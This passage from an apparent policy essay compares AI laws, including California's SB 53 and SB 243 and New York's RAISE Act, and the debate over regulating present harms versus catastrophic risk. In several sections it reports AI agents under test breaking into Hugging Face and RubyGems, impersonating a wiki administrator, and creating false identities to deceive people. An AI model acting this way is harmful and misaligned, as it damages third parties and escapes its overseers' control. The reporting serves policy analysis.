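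SB 243 is much more specific. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, publish it and refer people at risk to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for the bill.

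The two laws complement each other. SB 243 is meant to prevent harms such as the death of a single teenager, which does not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. A company such as OpenAI may have to obey both laws for the same model.

Neither law has produced much official evidence yet. Operators of companion chatbots do not have to start reporting crisis referrals to the state until July 2027. The California Legislature exempted SB 53's incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot see how many have been filed. The first anonymised summary of those reports is due by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

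### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December only after the legislature agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department is an unusual choice for AI safety, but it has long supervised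 banks and insurers, including their cybersecurity.

The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so it has no results yet. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The similarity makes compliance cheaper for companies, but it also means a mistake in one state's definitions may reappear in the others.

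### What separate laws make easier

Separate laws can require different kinds of proof. Somebody can check one part of SB 243 by opening an account as a 15-year-old and waiting three hours for a reminder. No such test exists for whether a company has prevented a catastrophe. Because the catastrophe has never happened, legislators also cannot calculate a rule's costs and benefits in the usual way, by comparing outcomes with and without it.

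SB 53 deals with this by making companies produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma. A government that acts too early may get stuck with useless rules, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. They see SB 53 as a way to learn enough to write better laws later. Amodei gives much the same reason why Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. If legislators had covered chatbots and catastrophic risks in one bill, they might have applied the weaker standard to chatbots, where it isn't needed, or the stricter one to catastrophic risks, where nobody could meet it.

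Regulators can also specialise, which helps because few people could handle both present harms and AGI risk well. The European Commission has a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise on AI, but labour inspectors know far more than those scientists about how employers treat applicants. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports about frontier models, and the Office of Suicide Prevention will receive reports about companion chatbots.

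It is less clear that separation makes agreement easier. A legislator who thinks talk of superintelligence is nonsense can still vote for a separate bill to protect children from chatbots. But the EU reached agreement by combining subjects. A member of parliament who disliked the delay for hiring software could support the Omnibus because it banned nudification apps. Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators in the European Parliament, defended the combination in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, saying that the law extended deadlines while "strengthening protections where possible". The state laws on catastrophic risk probably won support mainly because legislators had removed their strictest provisions.

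### The attack that SB 53 did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53, although it harmed nobody physically. About 700 of the agents that OpenAI was testing took part over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold.

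SB 53's definitions make this understandable. Regulatory Oversight (2025) lists what counts as a critical safety incident:

- Stolen or altered model weights, if somebody dies or suffers an injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real.
- Loss of control over a model, again only if somebody dies or suffers an injury.
- A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside testing and makes a catastrophe significantly more likely.

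The law on catastrophes did not cover the attack, because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the agents were taking a test. OpenAI had lost control of the agents in the ordinary sense, but not as the law defines it. SB 243 did not apply either, because it covers companion chatbots.

The separation is only partly to blame. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was also about catastrophes. But it would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if none had occurred. That would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

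California took another route when Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated OpenAI, served it with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The claims Xinhua describes rely on two old, general areas of law, unfair competition under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, as well as penalties and the surrender of profits. OpenAI has said that it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

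This gives some support to critics such as Moschella and Lind, who would rely mostly on existing law, because a state with no suitable AI rule could still take a powerful company to court. However, it did so four months after the attack, and only an investigation revealed how much the state hadn't known. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27.

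General law may also be a weak deterrent. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted every undisclosed incident as one violation, the penalty would be roughly $130,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers misled, and the total could then be enormous. Because the penalty depends so much on how a court counts, a company cannot easily plan around it.

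### Risks that change category

Hacking moved from AGI risk to present harm because models improved faster than legislators revised their definitions. When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a cyberattack by AI agents that no one was directing was mainly hypothetical. By July 2026, Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems and Hugging Face. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now "serious, documented concerns".

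Some laws allow for changes of this kind. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold for computing power without a new act of parliament, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to how SB 53 defines the developers it covers. Those powers help when a dangerous model falls outside the rules because it is too small. They would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was clearly a large frontier developer and the gap was in the list of incidents.

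A better remedy would be to separate the duty to report from the duty to prevent. Aviation authorities investigate serious near misses as well as crashes, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent left its test environment or entered somebody else's computer, however little damage it did. Legislators could keep separate laws on chatbots, hiring and catastrophic risk, and require that the reports go to every regulator that might need them. The Carnegie report recommends more generally that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

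Such a rule would make companies report many trivial events, and officials might miss the important ones among them. Companies might also run fewer tests if each failure brought questions from a regulator, which is presumably one reason California's definition leaves out deception during testing. A narrower exception could cover only tests that stay inside a company's own systems, so companies would still have to report when an agent reaches anyone else's.

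## Do rules for present harms prepare governments for advanced AI?

California's law on catastrophes did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that a rule written for one danger may be of little use against another. Some legal scholars are more hopeful and make a complementarity argument: rules for present harms also prepare governments for advanced AI, and concern about catastrophe helps legislators pass those rules. If they are right, a government can start with present harms without neglecting AGI.

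### How early rules could help later

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) summarise their longer law review article in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that regulators must oversee AI at every major stage, from design and training to deployment and later fine-tuning, to deal with either present harms or those from advanced AI. A program that screens job applications may learn in training to prefer men, and a more advanced system may learn in training to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. A regulator empowered to examine training could look for both faults. Once a law exists, legislators can also amend it to meet a new threat instead of starting from nothing.

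Rules for present harms best prepare governments for advanced AI when they let officials inspect the models. A regulator who enforces a requirement that chatbots remind users to take breaks does not learn how to examine a model's training.

Regulators would also gain expertise by doing the work. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) points out that American agencies lack money and staff who understand AI, and recommends higher pay and faster hiring. An engineer who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm learns how a model's answers change with the wording of a question, and that skill is just as useful for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. A lawyer who spends the same amount of time on discrimination claims learns much less that applies to advanced AI.

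Some tests address both present harms and the risks of advanced AI. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Tokson and colleagues note that an exercise meant to find toxic answers can also reveal how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Arnold and Toner are more critical of current red teaming, because developers usually test their own systems and nobody can reproduce the results. They want better measurement methods and independent auditors, supervised by a public body like the one that oversees American accounting firms. The government could begin by requiring an outside audit of some of the AI it buys.

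Courts could settle who pays when AI causes harm. Tokson and colleagues expect liability for self-driving car accidents to encourage careful testing more widely. But liability deters a company less once the possible damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It would therefore have far too little reason to spend money on safety. Liability also could not be enforced after human extinction.

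Companies that have to obey rules hire people to keep records, test products and delay a release if necessary. Self-driving cars offer some evidence that this work can help a business. Cruise lost its licence to operate and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo, and Uber sold its self-driving unit, which was notorious for neglecting safety. These are too few cases to prove much, though, and regulators can notice a car crash on a public street more easily than a failure inside a laboratory.

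Finally, successful rules might convince the public and legislators that governments can act on AI. Tokson and colleagues think that the difficult step is getting AI onto the political agenda, and that a politician who accepts one AI risk will be more open to another. But passing a chatbot law could also make further action less likely, if legislators then tell voters that they have dealt with AI. California passed its laws on chatbots and catastrophic risks in the same autumn, so at least there, one did not prevent the other.

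All these mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has compared governments that regulated present harms early with similar governments that did not. The mechanisms also take time to work, so a regulator that needs five years to become competent would be little help if transformative AI arrives in three.

### AI as normal technology

The most detailed case for preparing through ordinary policy assumes there will be enough time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures.

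Their forecast rests on a distinction between four stages:

1. Invention: researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. Innovation: companies turn the method into products.
3. Adoption: a person or firm decides to use a product.
4. Diffusion: use spreads through society as organisations, habits and laws change.

A technology can be invented suddenly, but there is a limit to how fast each later stage can happen. Electric motors were common for almost 40 years before they raised productivity much. Factories benefited only after their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines and found new ways to organise and train workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

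AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as who might commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

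They doubt that superintelligence will escape human control for a similar reason. An organisation gives a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that misunderstands its instructions should fail early. They regard systems that only pretend to behave well as an engineering problem, and expect AI to help detect them. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument poorly, because nobody had given those agents important work. The agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

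### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a chatbot to write a persuasive email. The request looks the same as an honest advertiser's, so a model that refused one would refuse both. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the attack whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email.

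By the same reasoning, they want governments to choose resilience over nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They expect nonproliferation to fail because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. It also leaves a society dependent on a few companies, so the theft of one model could defeat the policy.

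They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Purpose | Examples | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society generally | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Still helpful |
| Warn and defend | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, AI tools for defenders | Still helpful |
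| Spread control of AI | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Could make it harder to control |

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. Several of the measures in them are also sensible responses to present harms, so this part of their essay supports the complementarity argument. *AI Could Break Things; Let's Use It As a Wakeup Call* adds examples that barely involve AI. Better ventilation would slow the spread of both flu and a virus designed with AI. Making caller ID harder to fake would reduce fraud by people as well as by machines.

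The complementarity argument fails for the fourth group. Tokson and colleagues suggest that rules for present harms might usefully discourage open-source development, which is hard to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor want open models because these models help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. A government cannot both discourage and support open models, and the right choice depends on how close superintelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course.

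In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it restricts something before harm occurs, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal procedure. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 did all three. They compare AI with tools that for years have found software flaws faster than any person can. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders know their own systems better.

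In the same follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new capability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. They also concede that resilience demands a lot from governments, which must pass budgets, coordinate agencies and warn hospitals and schools. The US government has done little of this, so they understand why a quick presidential order looks tempting. Their strategy depends on governments having the ordinary competence that rules for present harms are supposed to build.

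Critics also question what can be concluded from calling AI "normal". The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that slow early effects do not make AI continuous with older technologies, though its policy conclusions are similar to those of the view it criticizes. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the case against drastic intervention does not apply to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

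### Common ground with "AI 2027"

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, the same month as "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Each side interprets new evidence through its own assumptions, so each view can seem almost self-evident to the people who hold it.

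Two months later, they and three of the people behind "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published a list of eleven points they agreed on. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* explains that participants in a two-day workshop had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

Most of the agreement depends on how both sides define "strong AGI": AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything faster and cheaper. Both accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs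 for at least 50 years.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect that once AI automates AI research, it will improve recursively, with each AI building a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that even then, other limits will constrain progress, such as a shortage of data that only real use can provide.

They still agreed on what governments should do now. Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Governments should hire technical experts and watch for a secret intelligence explosion, a rapid gain in capability that a company hides from the public. Nobody should give current AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Few of these measures are rules for present harms in the narrow sense, because most concern the development of AI, which rules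 on hiring or deepfakes barely address.

### What the progress of 2026 means for the forecast

All five jointly predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that AI has continued to prove other results. Alpöge contributed, so this proof was not fully independent, but the prediction already looks much too cautious for mathematics, more than two years before 2029.

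Both sides made that mistake, so it does not favour either. It is also consistent with one part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be slowest at producing knowledge that requires experiments on people or organisations, such as tests of drugs or economic policies. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer without such experiments.

The pace of AI research is more relevant to their dispute. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and that AI help with code caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic had commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the published version,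 saying it might help competitors.

The prediction in the joint text was that research would accelerate before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". Doubling the pace is close to dramatic, but it is not yet an explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next.

In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan denied that an intelligence explosion was near. The company's chart still put the highest level of automation at 0%. He compared AI research with software engineering, where many teams now let AI write almost all their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing, because it is hard to specify well enough to hand over to AI.

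The diffusion half of the forecast has held up better, since AI has not caused mass unemployment. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk to historians, describes people taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. According to a commenter quoted on the page *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test is harder to judge, because it depends on how often users would let an assistant fail and still say that it works.

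In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern (*What will be left for us to work on?*). This condition is honest, but it makes the forecast less useful for planning, because governments most need advice about what to do if the pattern breaks. Slow adoption of AI in offices is also little reassurance about security, because OpenAI's agents did their damage in 2026 without any business having to change how it worked.

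### What rules on use miss

Rules on use do not apply when a company uses its own model to build the next one, because no customer or job applicant is involved. Narayanan generally prefers regulating use to regulating development, but he thinks AI research without human involvement would be a better target for regulation than computing thresholds or superintelligence. He quotes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

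Definitions also become outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling a whole field, such as hiring or insurance, "high-risk". Software that reads scanned application forms and software that rejects applicants both belong to hiring, but only the second can end someone's chance of a job. They also object to rules that treat every decision as either fully automated or human. Under such rules, a company that invents a better kind of oversight, such as stopping the system only when it is unsure, might face the same paperwork as a company with no oversight.

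Tokson and colleagues would fix such problems by amending the law. An amendment is quicker to draft than a new statute, but it gives opponents another chance to weaken the original law. The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act, for example, postponed the rules on hiring.

Expensive early rules may also create opposition that makes later ones harder to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that sceptics of catastrophic risk organised during the fight over California's AI safety bill in 2024. Some were companies protecting their profits, but others objected that the state was restricting freedom over a danger it had not convincingly shown. That bill was about future catastrophes, so the EU's high-risk rules are a better example of a backlash against rules for present harms. Complaints about their cost helped to delay them.

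A narrow, low-cost rule is less likely to provoke such opposition, but it also does less to prepare a government. For example, hardly anyone will oppose a law that requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines, but regulators will learn very little from enforcing it.

### The case for existing law

Some writers on both the left and the right think governments should try the laws they already have before adding new ones. Wimbish and Dayen's article in The American Prospect, a left-wing magazine, is subtitled "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They point to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Competition law already restricts agreements among rivals, so a new arrangement for AI could leave the public with less protection.

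Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), makes the free-market case for relying on existing law. Chisholm writes that general law has no exemption for AI. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, civil-rights law covers algorithms that choose tenants and borrowers, and identity-theft laws apply to cloned voices. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm thinks thousands of judges deciding real disputes will learn more than legislators guessing at future ones.

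He also thinks regulators have poor incentives. They face hearings if they approve a drug that kills someone, but nobody notices the patients who die waiting for a drug they delayed. His other example is the American rule against flying drones out of sight without special permission. Amazon can afford to apply for permission, but many start-ups cannot, so a safety rule may protect the largest companies from competition.

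Wimbish and Dayen want existing law to restrain powerful companies, while Chisholm mainly wants to spare companies new restrictions. Their shared argument for relying on existing law works well when a victim knows what happened. Air Canada's customer knew what the chatbot had told him and that the airline had refused to pay. But an applicant rejected by software may never learn why, and the owner of a hacked computer may not know that an AI agent did it.

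Chisholm accepts a new rule before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to the danger. A duty to report serious AI incidents could pass this test. The danger is that companies keep such incidents secret. General law can't help a victim who doesn't know about them, and the remedy would require companies to disclose information rather than impose a ban.

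### Following one reporting duty

Suppose a law requires a company to tell a regulator within 15 days of learning that its chatbot may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A 16-year-old goes to hospital after the chatbot gives advice on self-harm. The parents complain, the company finds the conversation, and it reports what the model wrote and which safeguards failed. After several similar reports, the regulator notices that safeguards tend to fail in very long conversations, and tells every company to check for this.

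The regulator also needs to know how much each product is used. Suppose one company reports 20 injuries from 100 million conversations and another reports 10 from 10 million. The second company has half as many injuries but five times the injury rate (1 per million conversations, compared with 0.2).

The same duty could apply to an incident with autonomous agents. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another solve tasks. In May they began posing as the site's administrator, under a username that differed from the real one by a single Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before the public learned of it in September.

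| Part of the duty | Chatbot injury | Agents on the wiki | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that requires a report | Death or serious injury | Unauthorised activity that hurts nobody | No |
| Who must report | Company that offers the chatbot | Developer, perhaps before it sells the system | Only if the law covers unreleased systems |
| Who notices | Victim, family or doctor | Engineers or the site's owner | Partly |
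| Evidence | Record of the conversation | Record of the agents' actions and permissions | Yes, though there may be far more of it |
| Who investigates | Experts on children and product safety | Security engineers | Mostly not |
| Secure channel, penalties and protection for whistleblowers | Needed | Needed | Yes |

A government that already has the chatbot rule would save time because it could reuse the agency, secure channel and system of fines. But it would still need different experts and a new definition of what companies must report. Without these, OpenAI would not have had to send it a report about the wiki.

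The 15-day reporting deadline is also too long to help stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though it is short enough for finding a pattern in chatbot injuries. That attack lasted two and a half days, so even a 72-hour deadline would have been too long. A report can help prevent the next attack, but stopping one in progress would require the developer to warn the target immediately.

The wiki was one of three major incidents that Moody counted in 2026. Another happened while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing frontier models, and its agents created false human identities to deceive people. A duty that applied only to companies selling chatbots would not have covered this incident, because a government body was running the test.

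When no one is required to report AI incidents, researchers depend on journalists and volunteers to learn about them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the best-known database of AI incidents takes its cases from the news, so it includes only what reporters discover and find interesting. Arnold and Toner want a public system with the power to investigate, like those in aviation. Such a system could begin with injuries involving chatbots, but to prepare a government for AI agents, it would need access to AI laboratories from the start.

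### Agreeing for different reasons

Incident reporting appeals to people who disagree about much else. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend building AI policy on such measures through what constitutional lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave aside why. This makes sense when they share an urgent practical problem and cannot settle their deeper disagreement soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, since countries with very different beliefs endorsed the same rights.

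Stix and Maas support their proposal with three stories about scientists:

- Nanotechnology: in 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned the field into a caricature, and its members missed a chance to influence policy.
- Genetic engineering: at the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists and lawyers agreed on shared standards for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.
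- Missile defence: American scientists who opposed defensive missiles helped to bring about a 1972 treaty limiting them.

These stories are some evidence for cooperation, but only weak evidence for cooperation in which people set aside their different reasons. The scientists who opposed missile defence didn't need to do that, because they largely shared one theory of nuclear deterrence. Three chosen cases also can't show how often experts unite and still fail.

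The "AI 2027" exchange is a more direct test, and it meets both conditions. The two sides could not soon settle whether superintelligence was near, and AI companies were already trying to automate their own research. The two sides also backed transparency for different reasons, and neither had to change its forecast to sign. Kokotajlo and his colleagues want transparency mainly because a company might otherwise hide an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence about how people use and misuse AI.

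The EU's 2026 amendment combined the delay for hiring software with the ban on nudification apps, so it differed from an incompletely theorized agreement, in which everyone supports the same measure.

The five writers agreed on paper but had no power to pass anything. In their 2026 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the federal government had still taken no concrete action, even on measures both sides wanted, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame the government's trouble passing ordinary policy. Arnold and Toner had blamed the quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms, which gave industry lobbyists an opening. The agreement among the five writers is a poor test of that explanation, because most of the campaigners in both camps were not part of it.

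Agreement also gets harder once somebody has to draft the law. Campaigners against discrimination may want companies to disclose their training data first, while those who fear an intelligence explosion may care most about how much research AI does by itself. Requiring both will cost companies more and attract more opposition, but leaving one out may lose the supporters who wanted it.

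## Is it safer to legislate early or to wait for evidence?

People who agree on what an AI law should require can still disagree about when to pass it. A legislature that acts early has to guess what will go wrong, and may guard against the wrong danger. If it waits, it will know more, but it may end up writing the law in the weeks after a disaster, when voters are frightened and few members dare to object. The case against alarm includes both worries, though they support opposite conclusions about timing. CEI and ITIF want governments to wait for evidence, while anyone who expects a panic has a reason to want good rules in place before it starts.

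### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, they have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. A British royal commission in the early 20th century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. When people understood what exhaust fumes did to their lungs, whole cities already depended on driving.

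AI leaves less time between these two stages than cars did. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in that time. But a company can withdraw a model much faster than a city can tear up its roads, as Anthropic showed when the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5. This works only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

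Collingridge advised governments to choose options whose faults they could discover early and correct easily. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 100 experts helped to write, calls the AI version of Collingridge's dilemma the "evidence dilemma". Like the Carnegie report on SB 53, it describes a choice between early rules that may be useless and protection that may come too late. Collingridge worried mainly that people would come to depend on a technology. The evidence dilemma adds the possibility that AI's abilities will improve so suddenly that a danger becomes clear only after it has caused damage.

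### How much evidence is enough?

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce that understanding. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

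Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, respond to an earlier call of this kind, which many of the same researchers made in 2024. They accept that evidence is indispensable, but warn that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that have already happened are easier to study than unprecedented ones, and companies choose which of their own findings to publish. Industries have also used demands for proof to delay regulation. In the mid-1960s, tobacco companies kept calling for more research even though scientists had firmly linked smoking to cancer.

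A high standard of evidence favours action on present harms, even if loss of control over AI is the greater danger. But without any standard, a government would have to act on every frightening story it could not disprove.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and his colleagues want the first AI laws to help people identify and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such laws, including registers of advanced models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and his co-authors could support much of this list. These laws need less justification than a ban because they do less harm if the danger proves imaginary. It is harder to decide when a government knows enough to go beyond disclosure and restrict what companies may build.

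### Anthropic's changing position

Anthropic has advised governments since 2024 on whether to legislate early or wait for evidence. The company sells AI and has an interest in the rules it faces, so its advice is not impartial, but it shows how one well-informed organisation changed its mind as evidence arrived.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months. The company warned that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that held back progress without preventing disaster. It noted that about a year earlier it had said frontier models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. The hacking forecast was good. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two and a half years after making the forecast and in the same month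 that the 18-month period ended.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by then. In June the Commerce Department issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order looked a lot like the knee-jerk regulation Anthropic had predicted, although the administration's quarrel with the company probably contributed to it.

In 2025, Anthropic asked mainly for transparency. It supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal disclosure standard, and in early 2026 it backed a similar law in Illinois. Amodei says Anthropic learned from its own safety policy to distrust fixed requirements. When the company wrote a rigid list of precautions for future models, items that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, and the list missed some of the biggest risks. Similar mistakes in a law could take a legislature years to correct, while a company can correct its own policy fairly quickly.

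By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The new agency would require tests and could block or reverse a model's release. He still didn't want governments to go further than the evidence supported, but he wrote that stricter measures might be necessary if AI became more like nuclear material than like an aeroplane.

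Three months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had sped up AI research dramatically since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

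On 30 November he set out principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- Risk assessments: companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Testing: government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training.
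- Embedded evaluators: outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit: a much more capable model would have to wait before it could help build its successors.
- Pacing: the law would moderate how fast the whole industry's models improve.

Anthropic's requests mostly became stricter as the danger became easier to see, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy recommend. But legislatures act more slowly than the company does. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027. In the meantime, Anthropic has gone from asking for transparency to asking for mandatory testing, and then for limits on speed. A legislature that waits for each new piece of evidence may always pass laws based on the previous year's advice.

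### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the November plan as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He wrote that the plan would impose fixed costs that large laboratories "can absorb" but would be unworkable for the many small, custom models that businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

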